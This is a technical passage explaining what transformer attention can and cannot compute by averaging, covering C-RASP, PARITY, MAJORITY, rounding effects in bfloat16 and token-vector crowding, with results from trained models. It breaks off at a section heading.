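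To count how often P is true, a head uses W_Q = W_K = 0 and a value matrix that copies P's two coordinates into two blank ones. The construction sets P to false at the BOS token. If P is true at C of the i + 1 positions, the average of its second coordinate is

(C − (i + 1 − C))/(i + 1) = 2C/(i + 1) − 1

The feed-forward layer adds 1 and halves the result, which gives C/(i + 1). Every layer also averages a marker on the BOS token to obtain 1/(i + 1).

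Comparisons use the fact that counts are whole numbers. O(i) < C(i) means that C(i) − O(i) is at least 1, so C(i) − O(i) − 0.5 is at least 0.5 if the statement is true and at most −0.5 if it is false. Write x for this number divided by i + 1, and ε for 0.5/(i + 1). The feed-forward layer then applies a variant of the earlier test whose threshold shrinks with the length:

max(0, x + ε) − max(0, x − ε) − ε

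The result is ε for true and −ε for false. The layer also reduces every other coordinate to ε or −ε, so that normalisation enlarges them all to 1 or −1. For the first three brackets of `( ) ) (`:

| Position | O(i)/(i + 1) | C(i)/(i + 1) | x | Result | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.167 | −0.167 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 |

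The violation at position 3 now has the value 1, regardless of the text's length. This procedure destroys the counts, so the compiled network makes every comparison that needs a count in the same layer that computes the count.

The number of layers equals the depth of the program, which is the number of counting operations nested inside each other. Dyck-1 needs two layers, because N counts violations that themselves depend on counts. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) gives the width as two coordinates per variable plus a constant, and notes that more compact encodings may need fewer.

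Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, prove that each additional level of depth makes new tasks possible. Their examples use texts with alternating runs of a's and b's. One layer can track three runs, because an `a` belongs to the third run exactly when a `b` comes before it. Distinguishing the second run from the fourth takes another layer, because both consist of b's and only those in the fourth run come after an `a` that follows an earlier `b`. Trained one-layer transformers reached 100% accuracy with three runs but 22% with four, while two-layer ones reached 100% with four and 51% with five.

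### When C-RASP and softmax transformers are equivalent

Compilation shows that softmax transformers can do everything C-RASP can. The converse is more surprising, because softmax heads can weight tokens unequally. According to Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, a C-RASP program of depth k recognises a language exactly when some softmax transformer with k layers does, under these conditions:

- the transformer has a causal mask and a BOS token
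- it has no positional encodings
- it rounds its numbers to a fixed number of bits, except for the sums inside attention

The proof relies on rounding, which limits a vector with d coordinates of p bits each to at most 2^(pd) values. For any one query, each possible key therefore has a fixed weight, and the head's result is a ratio of weighted sums of counts, where each count is the number of tokens with a particular vector. C-RASP can compute and compare such sums. But the program cannot change what it counts based on the query, so it must compute counts for every possible query.

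Altabaa and colleagues estimate that this translation needs roughly d × p × 2^(pd) counts per layer. For 64 coordinates of 8 bits each, which is tiny for a language model, 2^(pd) is more than 10^154. The equivalence therefore shows which tasks are possible for a network of some size, but that size may be impractical. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) reaches a similar equivalence for D-RASP, a language that allows unequal weights. A fragment of D-RASP computes exactly the same functions as C-RASP if its operations round their results and its parameters are rational.

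The exception for sums inside attention also matters because, if a transformer rounds everything, its attention weights become zero in a long enough text. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) cites a result that fixed-precision transformers are equivalent only to C-RASP₊, a fragment without negative coefficients. C-RASP₊ can test whether a text has at least three a's, but it cannot compare two counts that may both grow without limit, so it cannot express MAJORITY. The two results define "fixed precision" differently, and neither definition matches real hardware exactly. For texts up to a given length, the distinction between C-RASP and C-RASP₊ mostly disappears, because an efficient procedure can translate any C-RASP program into C-RASP₊.

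### Looking up an item on request

Altabaa and colleagues use a simple retrieval task to show that the overhead of preparing for every query is unavoidable, not just a weakness of that particular proof. The text lists 2^m items. Each has a key made of m signs, such as (+1, −1, −1) for m = 3, and a value of +1 or −1. Every possible key occurs once. The last token is a query that contains one of the keys, and the network has to return that key's value.

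A uniform head averages the list items in the same way for every query, so its averages have to contain the answers to all 2^m possible queries at once.

To turn this into a bound, let L = 2^m and suppose a C-RASP program uses s counts. After the L items, each count is a whole number from 0 to L, so the counts together can take at most (L + 1)^s combinations of values. At the last position, each count either stays the same or rises by 1, depending only on the query and on earlier variables in the program. The program's answer is therefore a function of the query and the counts after the L items.

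There are 2^L ways to assign values to the keys. If two of them led to the same counts, they would still differ in the value of at least one key. On a query for that key, the program would give the same answer for both lists, and one of the answers would be wrong. Each assignment therefore needs its own combination of counts:

(L + 1)^s ≥ 2^L, so s ≥ L/log₂(L + 1)

This is of order 2^m/m. For m = 2, the list has 4 items and 16 possible assignments. One count has only 5 possible values, so the program needs at least two counts. The argument holds for programs of any depth, because the s counts include counts of counts.

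A program with L counts can solve the task. For each key, it counts the items with that key and the value +1, which gives 0 or 1. When the query arrives, the program selects the count for the query's key. The lower bound is thus within a factor of about m of what is achievable.

The argument for uniform transformers is similar, with sums of values in place of counts. In a network with D layers and p-bit numbers, each coordinate of a head's values adds up to one of at most 2^(p+m) possible sums over the list. If all the heads in all the layers have V value coordinates between them, they can distinguish at most 2^(V(p+m)) lists, so

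V ≥ 2^m/(p + m)

If each layer has at most d value coordinates, then V is at most D × d, so the width d must be at least 2^m/(D(p + m)). Adding layers or precision reduces this minimum width at most in proportion, while each additional sign in the key doubles the length of the list.

### The same task with one softmax head

A softmax head can compare the query with each key, so it needs only m + 2 coordinates: m for the key, one for the value and a blank one for the result. The query token has the value 0. W_K copies the key, W_V copies the value, and W_Q copies the key and multiplies it by

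β = ½ log(3m)

The dot product of two keys is m − 2t, where t is the number of signs in which they differ. The requested item therefore gets the highest score, βm, and each differing sign lowers the score by 2β, which divides the weight by 3m. (The construction leaves out the division by √d_k, which W_Q could absorb.)

The query token contains the same key as the requested item, so both get the same weight, but the query's value of 0 adds nothing to the result. With A = (1 + 1/(3m))^m, which is always below 1.4, the weights are:

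| Token | Share of attention | m = 10 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested item | 1/(1 + A) | 41.9% | 41.8% |
| Query token | 1/(1 + A) | 41.9% | 41.8% |
| All other items together | (A − 1)/(1 + A) | 16.2% | 16.4% |

Even if every other item has the opposite value, the requested item outweighs them by more than 25 percentage points. The result therefore has the right sign, which the network returns as its answer. For m = 20, the requested item gets about 42% of the weight in a list of more than a million, whereas a uniform head would give it about 0.0001%.

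The next table compares how the three sizes grow in a uniform network with four layers and 16-bit numbers. It omits constant factors.

| Quantity | Order of growth | m = 10 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the list | 2^m | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Counts in a C-RASP program | 2^m/m | 102 | 52,429 |
| Width with uniform attention | 2^m/(D(p + m)) | 10 | 7,282 |
| Width with one softmax head | m | 10 | 20 |

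Because of the missing constants, the numbers are useful for comparing growth but are not exact sizes. For m = 10, the softmax construction needs a width of 12, and the bound does not establish an advantage for softmax. For m = 20, the softmax construction needs a width of 22, and the uniform network must be more than 300 times as wide as the softmax network.

### What happened in training

Altabaa and colleagues also trained both kinds of network on this task, with m from 2 to 6, which gives lists of 4 to 64 items. The uniform models had W_Q and W_K fixed at zero, while the softmax models learned them. The smaller design had one layer, one head and a width of m + 2, and the larger had four layers of four heads and a width of 256. Both designs had feed-forward layers, layer normalisation and a BOS token, but no positional encodings. They trained each model on 524,288 examples, with the items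 in random order, and repeated every combination of m, network kind and design five times, for 100 runs in total.

| Model | m = 2 | m = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, small | 100% | 100% |
| Softmax, large | 100% | 100% |
| Uniform, small | up to 90% | about 55% |
| Uniform, large | solved | about 55% |

Guessing would give 50%. The softmax models reached 100% in every run, including those for the values of m in between.

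The result is in the direction the theorem predicts, but the theorem does not explain the failures at m = 6. For 64 items and 16-bit numbers, it requires only 64/22, or about 3, value coordinates in the whole network. The small uniform model had a width of 8, and the large one had a width of 256, more than enough for one count per key. At least for the large model, the likelier explanation is that training did not find the solution. Altabaa and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty in learning may have contributed. Testing the size limit itself would require much longer lists or a uniform network with hand-set weights.

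### Other tasks that counting cannot solve

The counting argument also applies to tasks that do not look like retrieval. Dyck-2 has two kinds of bracket, and each closing bracket must match the kind of its partner. `( [ ) ]` is wrong, although the round and square brackets are each balanced. There are 2^100 possible sequences of 100 opening brackets, and each requires a different sequence of closing brackets. A program with ten counts can distinguish at most 101^10 of them, which is less than a billionth of the total. A fixed C-RASP program therefore fails once the nesting is deep enough. If the nesting has a maximum depth, a program can keep separate counts for each kind of bracket at each level, and Altabaa and colleagues give such a program, with counts nested three deep.

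Chain of thought, in which the network writes intermediate steps before it answers, removes some limits but not this one. Jiang and colleagues prove that C-RASP with chain of thought can recognise any language that a computer can recognise, provided that the order of the tokens doesn't matter. The program simulates a machine with several counters, using the tokens it writes to record each change to them. But it cannot recognise palindromes, texts that are the same forwards and backwards. The later steps have access to the first half of the text only through a fixed number of counts, and there are too many possible first halves for those counts to distinguish. If information about the distance between tokens is added, C-RASP with chain of thought can recognise every language that a computer can.

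Another difficulty is the basic induction task, in which a model has to find the previous occurrence of the current token and return the token that followed it. For `a c b a`, the answer is `c`. Altabaa and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program can do this at every length if the vocabulary has at least four tokens. Yet they trained small transformers that solved the task, even on inputs longer than those in training. The two results are compatible because the equivalence with C-RASP covers transformers without positional encodings and texts of unlimited length, while the experiments included models with positional encodings and stopped at size 256.

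## Where averaging breaks down: long sequences and large vocabularies

The constructions so far assume exact arithmetic, and most of them give each kind of token its own coordinate. But in a long text, each token contributes very little to an average, and rounding can remove that contribution. In a large vocabulary, the vectors of different tokens overlap, so an average mixes up their counts.

### How much one token can change

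If a uniform head reads n tokens and the value of one of them changes from v to v′, the other n − 1 terms of the average stay the same. The head's result therefore changes by

(v′ − v)/n

If a head averages the tokens in a text of 1s and 0s, changing one token changes the result by 0.1 in a text of 10 tokens and by 0.001 in a text of 1,000.

If the scores stay within a fixed range, unequal weights only delay this effect. When the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no weight can exceed exp(δ)/n, where n is the number of tokens. For the smaller Gemma model's average spread of 5.69, this limit is 296/n. It has no effect in a text of 100 tokens, but in a text of 4,000 it caps each token's weight at 7.4%.

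Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, extended the argument from one head to a whole transformer. If one token other than the last changes, the final vector at the last position changes by at most a constant divided by n. The lemma has three conditions:

- The numbers of layers and heads do not grow with n.
- The scores stay within fixed bounds, as they do if the token vectors and positional encodings are bounded.
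- Everything that acts on one position at a time, such as the feed-forward layer, is Lipschitz continuous. This means that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input.

The proof traces how a change to token i spreads through the layers. The vector at position i changes by an amount that does not shrink with n, because each position keeps its own vector. The change affects every other position only through that position's attention weight on i, which is at most a constant divided by n.

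In the next layer, position j again receives the large change at i multiplied by a weight of order 1/n. The other positions have changed only by amounts of order 1/n, and their weights sum to at most 1, so their combined effect is also of order 1/n. The attention weights also shift slightly because some queries and keys have changed. Hahn's proof omits this shift, but its total is also of order 1/n, so the conclusion holds. The feed-forward layer then multiplies the change by at most a constant.

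The constant grows exponentially with the number of layers and with the size of the largest score, so the lemma may have no practical effect at ordinary text lengths. Hahn acknowledges that for any maximum length, some transformer makes no mistakes up to that length. But the number of layers or heads, or the size of the weights, has to grow with the maximum.

### PARITY: correct answers with almost no confidence

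PARITY is the task of deciding whether a string of 1s and 0s contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any token changes the answer. In MAJORITY, changing one token can change the answer only if the numbers of 1s and 0s are almost equal.

Average sensitivity measures this difference. It is the number of tokens whose change would alter the answer, averaged over all texts of a given length. For texts of 101 tokens, it is 101 for PARITY and about 8 for MAJORITY.

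Changing one bit of a long text switches its number of 1s between odd and even, but by the lemma, the final vector stays almost the same. A Lipschitz continuous output layer must then give both texts almost the same probabilities. Hahn concluded that a transformer's predictions for PARITY approach chance level as the text grows.

Low-confidence answers can still be correct. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a two-layer transformer that recognises PARITY without error at every length. The network computes its answer from the vector of a classification token, CLS, at position 0. Let n be the number of tokens including CLS, and k the number of 1s. Each token's vector includes i/n, where i is the token's position, and a coordinate that is 1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones.

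1. A uniform head averages the 1s and the CLS token, which gives k/n and 1/n.
2. The feed-forward layer compares k/n with i/n at each position, using the same kind of equality test that recovers a count. It writes 1/n at position k and 0 everywhere else.
3. Two heads in the second layer average this mark. One has a score of c for odd positions and −c for even ones, and the other has the opposite scores. The network subtracts the second head's result from the first's, so the difference is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

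For `1 0 1`, n is 4 and k is 2, so position 2 gets a mark of 1/4. With c = 1, the first head gives that position a weight of 0.060 and the second gives it 0.440. The difference is (0.060 − 0.440)/4 = −0.095, which correctly indicates an even number of 1s.

When n is even, the size of the result is

s = 2 tanh(c)/n²

where tanh(c) is always below 1. The network turns this into a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−s)) for the correct answer. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the average of −log₂ of that probability. It is 0 for a correct answer given with certainty and 1 bit for a coin toss. For c = 1:

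| n | Size of s | Probability of the correct answer | Cross-entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.095 | 0.524 | 0.933 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.504 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.00015 | 0.50004 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000015 | 0.5000004 | 0.999999 |

Chiang and Cholak implemented the network and confirmed that it made no mistakes on texts of length 1 to 1,000, but its cross-entropy approached 1 bit. Multiplying s by a constant in the output layer helps only up to a certain length. To reach a probability of 0.9 at n = 1,000, the constant would have to be about 1.4 million.

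The construction needs i/n, which depends on the length of the text. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) removes this dependence with a three-layer network that uses neither masks nor layer normalisation. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) gives a four-layer softmax network that also uses no layer normalisation and works with or without a causal mask.

The 2026 paper also proves that one layer with a single head cannot compute PARITY. Any function that such a layer computes has an average sensitivity of at most about √n, ignoring powers of log n. MAJORITY is just within this limit because its average sensitivity grows in proportion to √n, but PARITY's is n.

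The networks that do compute PARITY are also fragile. In Chiang and Cholak's construction, one entry of the value matrix must be exactly 1 for the first head to return k/n. If it is 1.002 and the text has 500 ones, the network marks position 501 instead of 500 and gives the wrong answer. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that, for every transformer that computes PARITY, arbitrarily small changes to its parameters cause a high loss on long enough texts. Such networks therefore occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible parameters, which helps explain why training rarely finds them.

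Writing intermediate steps avoids the problem. If the network writes down after each token whether the number of 1s so far is odd, each step depends only on the previous answer and the next token. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that with unique-hard attention, the number of steps must grow in proportion to the length of the text, so this method uses about as few steps as possible.

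### What layer normalisation repairs

Layer normalisation can restore the network's confidence because it divides by the size of the vector. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that erases everything except the result s and its negative, leaving (s, −s, 0, …, 0). In a vector of d coordinates, normalisation turns s into √(d/2) or −√(d/2), however small s was. The output layer can then multiply this value by a constant large enough to make the cross-entropy as low as desired.

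This works for any task that such a transformer already solves exactly. It does not contradict the lemma, because dividing by a standard deviation that can be arbitrarily close to zero is not Lipschitz continuous.

But real implementations include a small constant, ε, which makes normalisation Lipschitz continuous again. The table shows what normalisation does to the values of s from the previous table in an 18-coordinate vector.

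| n | s | Normalised, ε = 0 | Normalised, ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.095 | 3 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 3 | 2.55 |
| 100 | 0.00015 | 3 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000015 | 3 | 0.00048 |

The experimental results matched this: with ε = 0, cross-entropy did not depend on length. With a positive ε, cross-entropy was lower than without normalisation but still rose towards 1 bit as length increased.

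Compiled C-RASP programs have the same problem, because they use normalisation to enlarge small true-or-false values to ±1. At the thousandth position, counting BOS, those values are ±0.0005. With ε = 0.00001, normalisation enlarges them only to ±0.16.

### What multiplying the scores by log n repairs

Some tasks depend on a single token whose position is known. Chiang and Cholak's example is FIRST, the task of deciding whether a text starts with `1`. The lemma applies here too, because changing the first token changes the answer. The remedy is to give that token more weight.

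Suppose a head gives the first token a score of c and all others a score of 0. Its values are 1/2 for `1` and −1/2 for everything else, including CLS. On a text that starts with `1` and continues with zeros, the first token outweighs the rest only if

exp(c) > n − 1

With c = 3, exp(c) is 20.1, so the head is reliable up to n = 21 and fails on this text at any greater length. Training on short texts does not push c higher than those texts require.

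Multiplying every score by log n changes the first token's factor from exp(c) to n^c. With c = 1, this factor is n, which always exceeds the other tokens' total of n − 1. With c = 2, the first token's share of the attention is n²/(n² + n − 1), or 99.9% for n = 1,000, so the answer is correct with high confidence. The lemma no longer applies because the scores now grow with the length of the text.

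Chiang and Cholak trained small transformers on FIRST with texts of length 10, 30, 100 or 300 and tested them on length 1,000. Models with the scaling reached perfect accuracy at every training length. Models without it were less accurate, and those trained on length 10 did hardly better than chance.

The scaling also helped somewhat in English-to-Vietnamese translation. For models trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, it raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 11.4 to 12.4. When training and test sentences had similar lengths, scaling made no significant difference (32.6 without it, 32.5 with it).

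Multiplying attention scores by log n does not fix the construction for PARITY, which depends on every token equally. The first head's scores are all zero, so scaling leaves them unchanged. In the second layer, tanh(c) becomes tanh(c log n), which is still below 1, so s still shrinks like 1/n².

### Rounding the finished average

A small difference is useful only if the computer can represent it. Many large models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/256 (about 0.0039) apart.

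Suppose 600 of 1,000 tokens are `a`. The true mean is 0.6, and the nearest bfloat16 number is 154/256, or about 0.6016. The means for all counts from 600 to 603 round to this same number, so no later layer can distinguish those counts.

More digits move the problem to longer texts. The table applies to means between 0.5 and 1.

| Format | Gap between neighbouring numbers | Counts sharing one value, 1,000 tokens | Counts sharing one value, 1,000,000 tokens |
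|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 1/256 | about 4 | about 3,900 |
| float16 | 1/2,048 | 1 | about 490 |
| 32-bit | 1/16,777,216 | 1 | 1 |

The gaps between representable numbers are narrower near zero, because floating-point formats such as bfloat16 keep a fixed number of significant digits rather than decimal places. For example, bfloat16 easily distinguishes 1/1,000 from 2/1,000. In long texts, exact counts can therefore be recovered for rare tokens but not for common ones. For any text length, bfloat16 can distinguish neighbouring counts up to about 128, but above 256 some neighbouring counts round to the same value.

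Floating-point numbers are more closely spaced near zero, so a construction can reduce rounding error by placing its decision threshold there. For a text with 501 ones and 500 zeros, the fraction of ones is 0.5005, which bfloat16 rounds to 0.5, the same as a tie. The MAJORITY head instead averages the values 1 and −1 and returns 1/1,001, which bfloat16 represents with an error well under 1%.

The head also has to write its result to a coordinate that is zero, or at least doesn't already contain a large number, because rounding can otherwise erase the result. Just above 1, bfloat16 numbers are 1/128 apart, so adding 0.001 to a coordinate that contains 1 leaves it unchanged.

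The PARITY construction depends on distinguishing i/n from k/n when they differ by only 1/n. In bfloat16, it fails on texts much longer than 256 tokens, because i/n rounds to the same value at several neighbouring positions. The feed-forward layer then cannot mark just one of them, and marks at odd and even positions can cancel out.

### Rounding while adding

So far, rounding has affected only the finished mean. Rounding the running total after every addition can cause much larger errors.

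Suppose all 1,000 tokens are a's with value 1, so the true mean is 1. Each attention weight is 0.001, which bfloat16 stores as about 0.0009995. If a program adds these weights one at a time and keeps the total in bfloat16:

- The total grows almost correctly until it reaches 0.25 after 255 tokens.
- From 0.25 to 0.5, neighbouring numbers are 1/512 apart. Each weight is slightly more than half that gap, so every addition rounds up to 1/512, almost twice the correct amount.
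- The total reaches 0.5 after 383 tokens. The gap is now 1/256 and each weight is only about a quarter of it, so every further addition rounds down to nothing.

The head returns 0.5 instead of 1, an error far larger than the 0.0016 that comes from rounding only the finished mean. It would also return 0.5 for 600 a's.

Software usually avoids this by keeping the running total in 32-bit numbers, even if the inputs and the final result have 16 bits. With 32 bits, a total above 0.5 keeps growing unless the weights are smaller than about one in 33 million. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on also helps, because each addition combines numbers of similar size.

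The same distinction separates C-RASP from its weaker fragment C-RASP₊, which matches transformers that round the result of every operation. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) describe such a transformer as an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. The running total in the example similarly passes through a limited number of values and then stops. As a result, if two of these transformers agree on all texts up to a certain finite length, they agree on all texts. That length depends on the size of the networks, the vocabulary and the set of available numbers. Henry et al. acknowledge that the constants are too large to give realistic figures for trained models.

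A single number needs at least log₂(n + 1) bits to distinguish every count from 0 to n, or 10 bits for 1,000 tokens and 20 for a million. Theorists therefore often let the precision grow in proportion to log n.

### More kinds of token than dimensions

Even with exact sums, a network can lose the counts if its token vectors have too few coordinates. Suppose three kinds of token have vectors of length 1 in a plane, at angles of 120 degrees:

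a = (1, 0)

b = (−0.5, 0.866)

c = (−0.5, −0.866)

The three vectors add up to zero, so the sums for `a b c` and `a a b b c c` are both (0, 0). With one-hot vectors, the sums would be (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2).

Knowing the length would be enough to distinguish these two texts. The dot product of a with the mean is the fraction of a's minus half the fraction of the other tokens, so

fraction of a = (2/3) × (a · mean + 1/2)

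This works because the three fractions add up to 1, which gives a third equation in addition to the two from the coordinates. With a fourth kind of token, even knowing the length may not help. If w, x, y and z have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the texts `w y` and `x z` have the same length and the same sum, but no token in common.

Other vectors can keep different texts from having exactly the same sum, but some sums will still be nearly equal. Suppose each vector is a single number, 1 for `a` and √2 for `b`. In exact arithmetic, different counts of `a` and `b` always give different sums. But 99 a's give 99 and 70 b's give about 98.995, so a later layer needs high precision and large weights to tell these texts apart.

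### Errors in a crowded histogram

Yehudai and colleagues study this problem for the task of counting how often the last token occurs. Let m be the vocabulary size and d the width of the token vectors. If d is at least m, the one-hot construction counts exactly, provided it includes the factor of n missing from the paper's formula.

If m is larger than d, the vectors can no longer all be at right angles. The network can still add up all the token vectors and take the dot product of the sum with the last token's vector. Suppose that all vectors have length 1, that the last token occurs c times, and that another kind fills the remaining n − c places. If the two vectors have a dot product of J, the result is

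c + (n − c)J

so the error is (n − c)J. When m is at least 2d, a theorem known as the Welch bound guarantees that some pair of vectors has a dot product of at least 1/√(2d − 1) in absolute value. A text made from that pair then has an error of at least

(n − c)/√(2d − 1)

Yehudai and colleagues set c = n/2 and n = d to get an error of order √n. For a model of fixed width, the same formula gives an error that grows in proportion to n. With d = 64 and half the tokens matching, the worst-case error is at least 4.4 for 100 tokens and 44 for 1,000. To keep the error below 1/2 for every text of 100 tokens, a model with m ≥ 2d would need a width of more than 19,600.

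Typical errors can be smaller than these worst cases. If the coordinates of each vector are randomly 1/√d or −1/√d, the dot product of two different tokens is about 1/√d in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. With d = 64 and a text of 100 different non-matching tokens, many of these errors cancel, and the total error is typically about √(100/64) = 1.25. If one non-matching token fills all 100 places, the errors don't cancel, and the typical total is 12.5.

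Crowded vectors cause more trouble for averaging than for looking up one token because the overlaps between them accumulate in a sum. For a lookup, Yang and colleagues allow dot products of up to 1/4 between different vectors, since the matching score only has to exceed each of the others.

### Limits that do not depend on the histogram

The √n error applies only to the method of adding vectors and taking a dot product. Yehudai and colleagues also prove a bound for transformers with any number of layers, provided that their weights are bounded. It starts from the fact that m vectors of length at most R cannot all be far apart in d dimensions. The two closest, u and v, are at most

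2R/(m^(1/d) − 1)

apart. Now compare a text of N copies of u followed by one more u with a text of N copies of v followed by u. The correct counts of the last token differ by N. In the first text, all the values are identical, so the average is the same whatever the attention weights are. In the second, every value is either the same or very close, so the average is too.

If the value matrices and feed-forward layers can magnify a difference by at most K, the network's error on at least one of the two texts is at least

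N/2 − KR/(m^(1/d) − 1)

When the width is fixed, m^(1/d) grows with the vocabulary, so the second term shrinks and the guaranteed error approaches N/2. The paper's commentary mistakenly states that m^(1/d) approaches 1 as m grows, which would make the bound useless, but the formula is correct.

The effect of vocabulary size m depends strongly on the width d. For d = 2, increasing m from 100 to 10,000 reduces the second term from 0.11 KR to 0.01 KR. For d = 64, the same increase only reduces it from 13.4 KR to 6.5 KR. For m = 100,000 and d = 4,096, the second term is 355 KR, so with N = 1,000 the bound restricts the network only if KR is below 1.4.

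Even when every token has its own coordinate, K has to grow with the text length N, because counts can differ by N while distinct one-hot vectors are always √2 apart. This growth is therefore not a result of crowding.

A different argument limits how well one layer can report the count of the most frequent token, however large its weights are. If no token repeats within either half of a text, the highest count is 2 when the halves share a token and 1 when they do not. Deciding whether two sets overlap requires exchanging an amount of information that grows in proportion to their size. The last position receives the first half only through h heads, each of which returns d numbers of p bits, so d × h × p must grow at least in proportion to the smaller of the vocabulary size m and the sequence length n.

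This argument also covers unequal attention weights, but it doesn't cover networks with several layers, because their intermediate positions can store and combine information. Yehudai and colleagues show that one uniform head with d = m is enough for this task, although the feed-forward layer needs a width of order m² to find the largest count.

### Experiments on vocabulary and length

Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to count tokens. The models had widths of 16, 32 or 64, and the texts were 50, 100 or 200 tokens long, with vocabularies of 16 to 512 distinct tokens. They trained each model on about 1.5 million texts and repeated each experiment five times. They divided the average error by the expected count, because larger vocabularies make individual counts smaller.

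The errors grew with the vocabulary, though wider models stayed accurate with larger vocabularies. Once the vocabulary size was well above the width, the models did no better than always guessing the average count. With a width of 64 and texts of 100 tokens, adding layers and heads reduced the errors and kept the models accurate up to a larger vocabulary, but their accuracy still declined beyond that.

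This pattern is consistent with crowding, although the results show a steady decline rather than the sharp transition at d = m described in the paper. Guessing the average also becomes harder to beat as the vocabulary grows. In a text of 50 tokens drawn from 512 kinds, most kinds do not occur, so guessing the average is already fairly accurate.

In a separate test, models trained on 50-token texts with 32 kinds of token had to count in texts of up to 400 tokens. Their errors rose sharply as soon as the texts exceeded 50 tokens. Crowding is one possible cause. Another is that the models used a learned vector for each position, so the vectors for positions after 50 were untrained. Also, if the models turned the mean into a sum by always multiplying by 50, they would get only one eighth of the true count at 400 tokens.

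The models also failed on tokens that never appeared in training, because the vectors for these were untrained too. Replacing the learned vectors with fixed random ones, or with a single coordinate for the token's number, kept the absolute error roughly constant as the vocabulary grew. But the expected counts shrink as the vocabulary grows, so a constant absolute error means a growing relative error.

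Models with three layers and three heads did barely better than guessing at reporting the count of the most frequent token, even with only 16 kinds of token. Since a width of 16 is enough for this task in theory, the models must have had difficulty learning the solution.

An earlier generation of language models also made more mistakes on longer lists. Yehudai and colleagues tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, all from 2024 and with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on lists of 5 to 30 numbers. The models had to answer without intermediate steps. Qwen and Phi, whose training included more code, mathematics or synthetic data, made smaller errors than the other two. Crowding is an unlikely explanation for these errors, because each list contained at most eight different numbers, far fewer than the models' widths.

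### Separating tokens before averaging

A feed-forward layer can separate overlapping vectors before a head in the next layer averages them. In the example with angles of 120 degrees, a · x is 1 for `a` and −0.5 for `b` and `c`. The layer can therefore write

max(0, a · x)

into a blank coordinate, which then contains 1 for `a` and 0 for the others. A uniform head that averages this coordinate returns the exact fraction of a's. More generally, if all vectors have length 1 and no dot product between different tokens exceeds J, the layer can use max(0, a · x − J)/(1 − J).

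The network uses one coordinate for each kind of token it counts this way, so the method suits tasks that involve only a few kinds, however large the vocabulary. If the last token determines which kind to count, the network needs either a coordinate for every kind that might come up or a method such as CountAttend.

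## Testing whether a trained model averages

A hand-built network shows what attention can compute, but training may find a different solution or none. Researchers test whether trained models average by measuring how well the models learn tasks that averaging can solve and by inspecting individual heads.

### Which counting tasks training solves

Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on MAJORITY, Dyck-1 and PARITY, among other tasks. They combined three model sizes, from 2 layers of width 64 to 8 layers of width 256, with nine ways of handling position. They trained each of the 27 configurations five times on 8,192 examples of size 8 to 32, then tested the models at sizes up to 256. In a separate experiment, they used the same size for training and testing a four-layer model with rotary encodings.

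| Task | Same size in training and testing | Trained up to 32, tested up to 256 |
|---|---|---|
| MAJORITY | solved up to 256 | solved |
| Dyck-1, unlimited nesting | solved up to 64 | solved by one model |
| PARITY | failed even at modest sizes | failed |

A model fails MAJORITY at size 256 if it is wrong on more than about 4.8% of texts. The numbers of 1s and 0s are equal in about 5% of the random texts and differ by only two in another 10%, so a rough estimate of the proportions is not enough to pass.

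For Dyck-1, the size is the number of bracket pairs. The models read correctly nested texts and had to list, after every bracket, the tokens that could legally come next. An opening bracket is always legal, a closing bracket only if a bracket is still open, and the end of the text only if none is. This is easier than recognising Dyck-1, because the model needs only one prefix mean, the surplus of opening brackets divided by the position. But the smallest positive value of this mean shrinks as the text grows, so a model trained on texts of 64 brackets has to detect a difference about eight times smaller in a text of 512.

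Only one of the 135 trained models did this reliably up to 256 pairs. It had four layers, a BOS token and no positional encoding, which are the conditions under which C-RASP programs compile into transformers. This match is suggestive, but the other four runs of the same configuration failed, and accuracy alone does not show how the successful model works.

With PARITY, the models could not even fit their training data. Trained on 65,536 texts of 8 bits each, they reached between 49.7% and 59.1% accuracy on those same texts. Only 256 different texts of this length exist, so a model could have solved the task by memorising them all. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is optimisation rather than what the architecture can express. The same kind of model could learn the parity of two or three fixed positions.

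They also trained models with W_Q and W_K fixed at zero, so that every head had to average. On many tasks, these models did substantially worse than the best ordinary models. The comparison somewhat favours the ordinary models, because it takes the best of 27 configurations for them and the best of only three sizes for the averaging models.

Large language models did worse than the small ones on MAJORITY. Altabaa and colleagues tested five, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, without letting them write intermediate steps. The models had some success on short inputs but failed as the inputs approached 128 bits. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at that size. All five are older than today's leading models, but the result shows that an architecture can support an algorithm that models don't reliably learn from ordinary text.

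### Comparing tokens or keeping an inventory

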